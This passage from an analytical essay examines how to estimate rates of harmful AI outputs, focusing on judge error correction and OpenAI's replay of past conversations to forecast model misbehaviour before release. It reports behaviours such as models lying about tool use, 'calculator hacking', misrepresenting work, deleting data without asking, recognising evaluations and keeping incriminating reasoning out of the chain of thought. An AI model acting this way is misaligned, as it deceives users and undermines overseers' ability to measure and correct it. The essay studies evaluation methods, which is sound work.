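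By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to check about 12 million harmless responses to bring the error from estimating the judge's false-positive rate down to 10% of the true rate in the example. Having people label a million random responses without the judge would give the same 10% error with far fewer labels, since about 100 of those responses would be harmful. Lee and colleagues find that the corrected judge has its biggest advantage over purely human labelling when the rate is near one half, but the rate here is about 1 in 10,000.

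People's time is better spent reading the responses the judge flags, of which there are 1,090 in the example. They would find about 90 real cases, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 100, with a relative error of about 11%. This calculation doesn't require the false-positive rate. Using the correction formula without reading the flagged responses would leave an error of about 37%, even if the assessor knew the false-positive rate exactly, because the number of flags varies by chance.

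Importance sampling does not remove judge error, because it estimates the target's flag rate, including false alarms. But it makes human checking easier, since people can read all 500 responses.

Checking the flagged responses doesn't find the harmful ones that the judge missed. If the judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels, the missed cases are probably mostly just below the threshold. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, recommend having people label extra items from the rarer score ranges, then weighting the results to match the full data. They warn against calculating the judge's error rates directly from such a sample. In the example, an assessor who labelled all 1,090 flagged responses and 1,090 unflagged ones would find about 1,000 false flags among 2,090 harmless responses. This would give an apparent false-positive rate of 48%, when the real rate is 0.1%.

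If the judge flags nothing, there are no flagged cases to read and the correction formula can't help. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a batch from an AI agent that handles transactions, where the judge recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. It concludes that a near-zero flag rate does not indicate the true rate. This is right when the judge cannot detect a particular kind of failure, since more samples would not reveal it. The conclusion is too strong if the judge's sensitivity is known and steady, because a judge that catches 20% of cases should flag some of them if there are many.

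### When the judge's error rates change

Every correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the responses under test as on those that people labelled. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the responses in other styles and had people label them again. The human labels hardly changed, but the judge from the HarmBench benchmark missed 36% of the harmful responses when they read like stories, up from 12%. An assessor who measured that judge's sensitivity on plain answers and used it to correct results on story-like ones would underestimate the rate of harm by about 27%.

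The four judges wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the harmless responses in their original style. The responses came from a set built around harmful requests, so the rates are probably much lower for recipes and spreadsheets, but a test this small can't show how much lower. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would have a 60% chance of making no mistakes on 50 harmless responses, yet it would wrongly flag about 10,000 in a million.

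A judge's error rates also differ between the models it grades, which is a problem when comparing a new model with an old one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The correction formula divides by this difference, so small errors become large when it is close to zero. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Labeling some responses from each model is safer.

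False positives may also explain part of the jump from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, a request that never drew a harmful response would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that humans checked 6,642 responses flagged by a StrongREJECT judge and, by the paper's counts, found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but it also reports that higher harm ratings were rarer, which fits the counts. Many of these responses came from jailbreaks that can garble a model's output, so the judge may do better on the plain requests that Angell and colleagues used.

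The result for Olmo-3-7B limits how much false positives can explain. Only 17.9% of its requests drew any flag, so if false flags fell evenly across requests, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's responses. False flags at that rate would account for only a small part of the 74.0%, unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's style of writing.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 responses, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. The judge marked 163, so it looks almost unbiased compared with the first person but seems to overstate harm by more than half compared with the second. There is no formula for deciding which person is right, so an assessor has to define what counts as harmful before anyone starts labelling, and publish that definition with the rate.

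## Combining the two by replaying past conversations

A developer with logs of its model's conversations can combine the two measurements without multiplying shares by rates. It takes real conversations between users and its current model, has the next model write a new response in each, and counts the responses that a judge flags. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. OpenAI has used it to forecast how often several models would misbehave after release, and has published both the forecasts and the outcomes for GPT-5.4.

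### How the method works

Williams and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. They draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest. The part they keep is the prefix.
2. The candidate model writes the next response to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
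3. An automated auditor searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. They add any important new kinds to the tracked categories, fix the judge's instructions for each category, and record the share of responses that the judge flags. These shares are the forecasts.
5. After release, they run the same judge with the same instructions on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

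Suppose someone sends ChatGPT ten messages about a dispute with a landlord, and the sample includes the sixth. The candidate model receives the first six messages and the old model's first five replies, and it writes a new sixth reply. The judge labels only that reply. The user's real seventh message is of no use because it responds to the old model's sixth reply, not the candidate's.

The method therefore measures one response at a time. If a user has been describing a delusion for thirty messages, the candidate model takes over after the old model has encouraged the user or calmed them down. The forecast doesn't capture how the conversation would have gone if the candidate had handled it from the start. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is somewhat reassuring about common misbehaviour,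 but less so about harms that build up slowly.

The fourth step matters because if the developer could still adjust the judge's instructions after release, a small change in what counts as harassment could make a wrong forecast look right.

### Why the method needs no classes

A uniform sample of user messages contains each context c with probability a(c), its share of use. The candidate then gives response x with probability p(x | c), and the judge labels it h(x, c). The expected value of a label is therefore:

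Σ a(c) × [Σ p(x | c) × h(x, c)] = Σ a(c) × r(c)

The right-hand side is the prevalence, so the plain average of the labels estimates it without anyone having to sort messages into categories such as coding and advice. In the first worked example, a sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 50,000 about coding, 45,000 asking for advice, 4,900 seeking emotional support and 100 harmful requests. The expected numbers of harmful responses are 0.5, 4.5, 4.9 and 1, respectively. They total 10.9, or 109 in a million, the same prevalence as before.

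With about 11 harmful responses, the relative error is about 30%, and lowering it to 10% would take roughly a million messages. The assessor can estimate expected harm instead of a count by multiplying each flagged response by its severity weight before averaging. Williams and colleagues report each category separately, without weights.

However, the average applies only to the deployment that supplied the prefixes. Someone who wants a figure for a companionship app has to reweight the sample by kind of use, which requires the classes that replaying otherwise avoids. The forecast also relies on the independence assumption, because the prefixes come from people who were using a different model.

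### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each time replaying conversations from the preceding model in the series. Their data covered four deployments, including the original GPT-5, and about 1.3 million conversations. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

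They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The other uses scores on OpenAI's benchmark of difficult conversations, which covers only nine of the categories. To convert these scores into rates, they fitted a line for each category to the scores and real rates of the three earlier models.

The simulation did best at forecasting the direction of large changes. When the real rate of one of those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the benchmark in 7 (54%). But three of the benchmark's six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 100%, so the benchmark couldn't forecast a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the benchmark in 7, and the remaining gap comes from two forecasts about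 violent wrongdoing. A benchmark that every model passes is certainly useless for forecasting, but these results are weak evidence about benchmarks on which models' scores can still differ.

The simulation's only error was serious. It forecast that the rate of disallowed sexual content would fall by a third from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the actual rate rose by two thirds.

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 20 categories and three releases. Any forecast that ranks the common misbehaviours above the rare ones will correlate strongly, because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 either way.

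The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
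| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Sum of all 20 categories | 1,206 | 1,222 | 1,444 |

The bottom row comes closest to a total with equal severity weights, though it counts a response twice if it falls into two categories. The simulation's total is 15% too low, and the total from GPT-5.2's rates is 17% too low. For the eleven kinds of disallowed content alone, the simulation does worse, with a total that is 29% too low, compared with 22% for GPT-5.2's rates.

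The formal test gave a similar result. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely the observed count was under that forecast, and found no overall gain over assuming the new model would have the same rates as the previous one (p = 0.66). A method with no advantage would do at least this well about two thirds of the time.

This scoring rule gives most of its weight to common behaviours, and the penalty for fabricated facts alone was larger than the simulation's whole deficit. The results for that category may be unreliable. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives in the category, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the category's judge as less precise than the others. Still, dropping a category because its result was bad would defeat the purpose of fixing the forecasts in advance.

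The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this and most of their other large errors to differences between the replay and the live product, and acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

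Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the third step, the search for new misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it in replayed conversations before release. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period. We can't infer much from one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, about how often the audit would miss something.

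### How much the verdict depends on details

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the table were therefore blind, but they were completed after the model's release. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its baselines. It had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and it had miscalculated the benchmark's forecasts. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better by comparison.

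| Version of the forecasts | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrected advantage over the benchmark is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the team says it should no longer count as confirmation because the correction came after the outcomes were known. A developer deciding whether to launch would have had the forecasts registered before release, which did not clearly beat either alternative.

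Williams and colleagues put more emphasis on categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of these 11 categories, the simulation was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was, compared with 3 of the 9 others. Large changes matter most to someone deciding on a release. But this split favors the simulation in the first group, because the previous model's rate is necessarily off by at least a factor of 1.5 there and by less in the second group. The developer also can't know before release which group a category will fall into.

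A simple adjustment might help. The simulation forecast 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, when the real figure was 63.4. It had understated harassment for GPT-5.2 as well, giving 37.6 when the real rate was 56.0. If the replay understates both models by the same factor, the ratio of the two simulated rates is still right, and the developer can apply it to the old model's real rate:

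56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4

Doing this for all nine categories in the benchmark comparison lowers the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.25. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives 1.4. The change improves four forecasts and worsens four, so nine categories are too few to show whether it makes forecasts more accurate in general. OpenAI has since moved toward this approach and reports the change between two simulations in its card for GPT-5.6.

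### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this can change how they behave. Suppose a model misbehaves at some rate when it suspects nothing and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be a hundredth of the real one.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with replayed ones and with six groups of conventional tests, which ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to elicit scheming. A separate run of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and 99% to 100% of the conventional tests. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from users who were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with school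 assignments.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not suspect one unprompted. So the team also searched the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it responds. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of the scheming tests.

These results strongly support replaying past conversations over inventing scenarios. They come from the easiest case, though, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate model has to continue from replies that another model wrote, which could be a clue that it is being tested.

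Newer evidence from coding agents is less reassuring. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received 57% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than Sol. But that check only excludes tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

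### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires only text. A coding agent also reads files, runs commands and sends network requests, and each step depends on the result of the one before. A single session can contain hundreds of these tool calls. By the time of the replay, the files and services have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live files and services could cause the leaks and deletions that the developer is trying to forecast.

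Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the tools' replies. By itself it did this badly, so they gave it four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command can get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

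The simulator can also use the original session to reproduce failures such as a lost connection. These failures are worth keeping because agents often misbehave after a tool fails unexpectedly.

To test the simulator's realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, although they also strengthened the judge.

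According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge in later tests, it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time for Sol itself and 42.6% for Astra. The lower figures may only mean that the new judge is better at spotting simulated endings.

Realistic sessions don't guarantee accurate rates of misbehaviour, so it is better to compare the simulated rates directly with the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such check, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions. The simulated rates matched the real ones, but only just within the margin of error.

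OpenAI has also roughly checked one forecast about a new model. Replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When its staff began using Sol, OpenAI saw increases of similar size in their real traffic. For Astra, the replayed tasks produced 34 severe flags, compared with 73 for Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI treats both sets of results as evidence about use inside the company and warns against reading them as direct measures of safety for customers.

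### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outsiders can follow the same steps with public conversations as prefixes if they can query the model. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with the real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

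Outside auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought either, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to spot without it. Hiding the chain of thought from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real ones. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate a common problem from a very rare one, but poor for estimating total harm, since a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would be compatible with anything from 1 to 110. A companion post adds GPT-5 and the older o3, for a total of five models, so its figures differ from the paper's.

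The forecasts were worst for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect most closely with agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories, but that number is not suitable as a correction factor. The post also gives an average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment. Since six of the eight are the agent-related ones, the two figures must come from different ways of averaging. A few very large ratios probably account for the 37.

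WildChat does badly here because of its age and content. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Few resemble a long task with tools. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in real use, although the original conversations, from 2023 and 2024, could not have contained an example.

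Anyone can run every company's models on a public dataset, which is its main advantage. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the rankings of those models on the two measures were nearly the same (rank correlation of 0.97).

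Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up, so they may be weak evidence that everyday failures predict dangerous ones. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Even a correct ranking doesn't supply the rates that the formula needs. The comparison with real rates covers only OpenAI's models, and the WildChat conversations were with earlier OpenAI models, so an auditor who used them for another company's product would be relying on an untested assumption.

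### Whether anyone can check the later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts for ChatGPT, but the figures are hard to compare between releases. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same simulation, it found about the same amount of disallowed content overall and no significant change in harassment. Yet the harassment forecast in the system cards fell by 85%, from 56 in 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5, quoted earlier, to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost all of that drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment.

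The comparison between the two models showed four statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, while bad responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, misrepresentation of work by about 30% and concealment of uncertainty by 10%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for the number of categories, so for every 20 categories with no real change, up to two would be expected to look significant by chance.

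OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only how faithful the replay is. A forecast could have further error because users may change what they do after a release.

To measure that accuracy, OpenAI would have had to compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's real traffic. It says it couldn't do this fairly because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime, and that it will prioritize such checks for future system cards. The fifth step of the method requires the same judge and instructions before and after release. A developer that improves its simulation between releases can still meet this requirement by keeping the old version and running it once more on the new model's traffic.

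## The assumption that user activity does not depend on the model

A replay shows how a new model responds to conversations that people had with an old one. If people use the new model differently, the forecast can be wrong even when the replay is perfect. To rule this out, an assessor has to assume that how much people use a model, and for what, does not depend on how the model behaves. This is called the independence assumption, and only some calculations need it.

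### Shares from one model and rates from another

If an assessor measures the shares and the rates in the same deployment, the formula gives the expected number of harmful responses regardless of why people used the model as they did. For example, if the model's flattery doubles the number of people who ask it about their relationships, the measured share already includes the extra requests. An audit of last month's harm therefore doesn't need the independence assumption.

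A forecast does need it, because the public hasn't used the new model yet. The assessor has to take the number of uses and the shares from the old model's logs, and only the rates from the new model. Subtracting this forecast from the new model's true total gives the error:

**true total − forecast = Σ (uses of kind c under the new model − uses of kind c under the old model) × new model's rate for c**

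A change in use therefore matters most in contexts where the new model often misbehaves. The first worked example has 1,000,000 messages and 109 harmful outputs a day. If 49,000 of those daily messages move from coding to advice after a release, the total rises to about 113 harmful outputs. If they move to emotional support instead, where the rate of harmful outputs is ten times that of advice, the total rises to about 158. A shift of only 10,000 messages from coding to harmful requests would add 100.

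The total number of uses can change as well as the share of each type. Williams and colleagues forecast rates per 100,000 responses, so even a perfect forecast would not predict the total number of responses. If a release increases the number of messages by 50% without changing the mix, every rate stays the same but the total harm rises by 50%.

Even if user activity does not depend on the model, the estimate can still be wrong because the mix of conversations can change over time. Williams and colleagues list several causes, including world events, the season, new third-party tools and new applications. A privacy update can also change the mix by changing which conversations the developer may replay. Most of these causes have little to do with how the model behaves. An assessor can reduce some of these errors by using more recent logs, but no log shows how people will respond to a model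 they haven't tried.

Research on forecasting rare behaviours usually assumes that user activity does not depend on the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small sets of test queries to forecast the worst behaviour over much larger deployments. They explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In a footnote, they add that data from a beta test can partly correct for a difference between the two distributions, though not for changes over time.

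For their misuse forecasts, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each dangerous substance and divided these into "evaluation" and "deployment" sets. Angell and colleagues similarly split 7,725 reworded requests at random, with 30% in one set and 70% in the other. Dividing one pool of queries this way guarantees that the assumption holds. That is reasonable for studying the effect of scale, but the accuracy of these forecasts is no evidence that real users' activity will stay the same.

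### Average use times average rate

The assumption also matters when no model is being replaced. Suppose an auditor recruits a panel of users, reads 50 of the model's responses to each, and calculates each user's rate of harmful responses. The auditor then multiplies the average of these rates by the number of users and by the average number of messages per user. The result is correct only if the number of messages a user sends is uncorrelated with that user's rate.

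To see why, write u for the number of messages a user sends and r for the rate of harmful responses that user receives. The true total is the sum of u × r over all users. Split each user's figures into the mean and that user's deviation from it:

u × r = (mean use + deviation in use) × (mean rate + deviation in rate)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The first is mean use × mean rate, which is the same for everyone. Two others multiply a mean by a deviation, and they vanish when we add up all the users, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The last is the product of the two deviations, and its average over users is the covariance of use and rate. So:

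**total = number of users × (mean use × mean rate + covariance of use and rate)**

The auditor's calculation leaves out the covariance. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 900 send 10 messages each and receive harmful responses at a rate of 0.0001. The other 100 receive them at a rate of 0.01. The table shows what happens if those 100 users send 100 messages each, and if they send one each.

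| | The 100 send 100 messages each | The 100 send 1 message each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean messages per user | 19 | 9.1 |
| Mean rate across users | 0.00109 | 0.00109 |
| Number of users × product of the means | 20.7 | 9.9 |
| Number of users × covariance | +80.2 | −8.0 |
| True total | 100.9 | 1.9 |

The product of the means is too low by a factor of nearly five in the first case and too high by a factor of about five in the second. The mean rate is the same in both, so the auditor couldn't tell the two cases apart by reading more responses from each user.

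We can also express the error relative to the auditor's figure. The true total equals the product of the means multiplied by

1 + correlation × (spread of use / mean use) × (spread of rate / mean rate)

where the spreads are standard deviations. In the first case this is 1 + 1 × 1.42 × 2.72, or about 4.9. The error is small if everyone uses the service about equally, or if everyone faces about the same rate. Neither is likely for a chatbot, because some people use it all day and most people never bring it anything dangerous.

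The same identity explains the benchmark error in the first worked example, with kinds of use in place of users. Harmful requests had by far the highest rate of harmful outputs but the least use, so the covariance between rate and use was negative, and the plain average gave 2,778 harmful outputs instead of 109.

The covariance doesn't depend on why use and rate are related. The total is 100.9 whether the 100 people send many messages because they enjoy what the model does for them or because they have a job that involves both constant use and risky subjects. The auditor can correct the error without knowing the cause, by weighting each person's rate by their number of messages. That gives 100.9 / 19,000, or about 0.0053 per message, which is the correct rate for the traffic. A replay that samples messages uniformly avoids the error because it does this weighting automatically.

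Sampling conversations doesn't avoid this assumption. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says it sampled conversations uniformly and regenerated the last response in each, but it reports the results per 100,000 turns. If it took only one response from each conversation, its harassment forecast leaves out any covariance between a conversation's length and its rate of harassment, and is too low if that rate is higher in long conversations.

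The cause of user activity matters when the model changes. If people sent many messages because of what the old model did for them, they may send fewer to a new model that behaves differently, and weighting the old data correctly won't reveal the drop.

### How much of the error for GPT-5.4 came from the conversations

Williams and colleagues measured how much it mattered that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations from GPT-5.2. After GPT-5.4's release they also had conversations from GPT-5.4 itself, so they could replay both sets with the same model. They made three comparisons:

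| First rate | Second rate | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations | The prefixes |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations | GPT-5.4's real rate | The replay environment |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4's real rate | The full forecast error |

The first comparison uses the same model and environment, so any difference must come from the prefixes or from chance. The second uses the same model and prefixes, so a difference suggests that the environment changed, for example because a search tool returned different results in the replay.

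If we write each comparison as the first rate divided by the second, the full error is the product of the other two errors, which can therefore cancel. For example, if old prefixes halve the rate of some behaviour and the replay environment doubles it, the forecast is exactly right.

Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. They say that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight of that error. They call the result somewhat surprising. OpenAI describes it as good news, because engineers can generally improve a simulation more easily than they can reduce a shift in what users send.

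A factor of 2.5 is still large compared with the changes the forecasts are meant to detect. By the published rates, only 6 of the 20 categories changed by at least that much between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the other 14, an error of that size would be larger than the real change.

On the other hand, the figure probably overstates the largest real shift, because it is the largest of 20 noisy ratios. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000, which is two or three cases in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, the size of GPT-5.2's. With so few cases, chance alone could easily produce a twofold difference.

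The estimate is also least reliable for calculator hacking, where the simulated environment was least accurate. If prefixes changed the simulated rate by a factor of no more than 2.5, then GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations produced at most about 4 cases per 100,000, compared with a real rate of 35.2, so the replay missed nearly nine tenths of the cases. The conversations that triggered the missing cases may have differed much more between the two deployments, and this comparison couldn't detect that.

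### New abilities, new users and other products

The decomposition supports using conversations from a few months earlier to forecast the next release of the same product. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by about three months, and both served the same kind of ChatGPT user. The comparison also captures other changes between the two samples, such as the season and the news. If all these changes together shifted no category by more than a factor of about 2.5, the effect of users responding to the model was probably smaller, unless the changes offset each other.

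It is a weak test of the independence assumption, though, because the two models behaved so similarly that users had little change to respond to. Williams and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and in 9 of the 20 the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5. To test the assumption properly, a developer would need a release that made some behaviour much more or much less common, and would then need to check whether the related requests changed too.

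Williams and colleagues also ran the test early, measuring GPT-5.4's traffic from 7 to 21 days after its release. Some users learn within days what a model will or won't do, but others learn it over months, from friends or from repeated attempts.

New abilities are a more serious problem. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a step change in a model's abilities. OpenAI calls the shift in users' prompts "a major concern", especially if people adapt to new abilities. Old logs can't contain requests that nobody had a reason to make. If a new coding agent can run a company's servers unattended for a week, people will give it access and tasks that they never gave its predecessor. OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra has this limit, because employees chose those tasks with earlier models in mind.

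A release may also attract new users who do not appear in the old logs, such as schools, companies or speakers of another language. They could use the model for a different mix of activities than existing users do, so the overall mix could change even if existing users behave as before.

The nearest evidence for other products is the WildChat experiment, in which old public conversations gave only somewhat less accurate forecasts than recent private ones, even though the data were so different. But Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT traffic, and they say that uses involving agents would need separate validation. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about a companionship app or an automated claims service.

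OpenAI now reports the change between two simulations, which makes the assumption more important. The comparison can cancel a distortion from the environment, but not an error from the prefixes, because both simulations use the same conversations. OpenAI's forecast that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40% is therefore a forecast of what would happen if users sent the same messages as before.

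The environment has also improved since GPT-5.4, so any shift in use accounts for a larger share of the remaining error. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic, so the decomposition for GPT-5.4 is still the main direct evidence about the size of the shift.

### Users' reactions to the old model

The assumption also matters within a single conversation. After the first message, every prefix includes the user's reactions to the old model's replies, so the replay measures the new model's rate in conversations that the old model shaped.

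Consider conversations of ten replies in which people describe a false belief. Suppose the new model encourages the belief in its first reply 10% of the time, while the old model did so 1% of the time. In each of the nine later replies, suppose the new model responds harmfully 20% of the time if the first reply encouraged the belief, and 0.1% of the time if it didn't. Count an encouraging first reply as harmful too. The expected number of harmful replies per conversation is:

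- in real use: 0.10 + 9 × (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 0.288
- in a replay of the old model's conversations: 0.10 + 9 × (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.127

The replay understates the harm by more than half, because only 1% of the later prefixes begin with an encouraging reply, whereas 10% would in real use. If we swap the models, so that the new one is safer, the replay gives 0.198, more than five times the real figure of 0.037, because the safer model has to continue conversations in which the older model had already given encouraging replies.

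In both cases the replay shows the right direction of change but understates its size. The old model's figure is 0.037 in the first case, so harm actually rises almost eightfold, while the replay shows it rising by a factor of 3.4. In the second case harm falls by 87%, but the replay shows a fall of 31%. This happens whenever one harmful reply makes later ones more likely. The replay would overstate the change if users reacted to a bad reply by correcting the model.

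Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. They report this in one sentence, without figures, and there are at least three possible explanations. Extra turns may have little effect on the behaviours they track, perhaps because most of these, such as inventing a fact, don't need a long build-up. Errors from the replay environment may have hidden an improvement. Or the simulated users may have been unrealistic enough to cancel the benefit of the extra turns.

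The error decomposition is better evidence that the effect is limited. Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, in which users had reacted to GPT-5.4's earlier replies. The difference between this replay and the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations therefore includes the single-turn effect and every other change in use. Even so, no category changed by more than a factor of about 2.5.

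That limit applies to averages over all conversations, which a few very long ones barely affect, and to two models that behaved similarly. Of the tracked behaviours, encouraging emotional reliance seems most likely to build up over time, and its rate was three times the forecast. At least a small part of that error must come from the environment, since 3 is more than 2.5. Most of the rest could come from the prefixes, but we can't tell from the overall limit whether it did.

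In addition to testing single turns, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 with simulated users who try to draw out bad responses over a conversation, and the GPT-5.6 card includes a test of this kind for mental health. In these tests, the candidate model's responses can affect how the whole conversation develops. But the simulated users are adversarial, so the results are conditional rates for unusually difficult conversations. To estimate prevalence from them, OpenAI would need to know how often real conversations with the new model develop in the same way.

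## How users who avoid or seek a behaviour bias the estimate

When a model's behaviour changes, some users may leave or stop making certain requests because the model does something they dislike (avoidance). Others may come, return, retry or steer a conversation to get something they want from it (seeking). Both reactions bias a forecast that combines an old model's usage with a new model's rates. An assessor can often tell in advance whether the forecast will be too high or too low, but there is little evidence on the size of the error for chatbots.

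### The direction of the error

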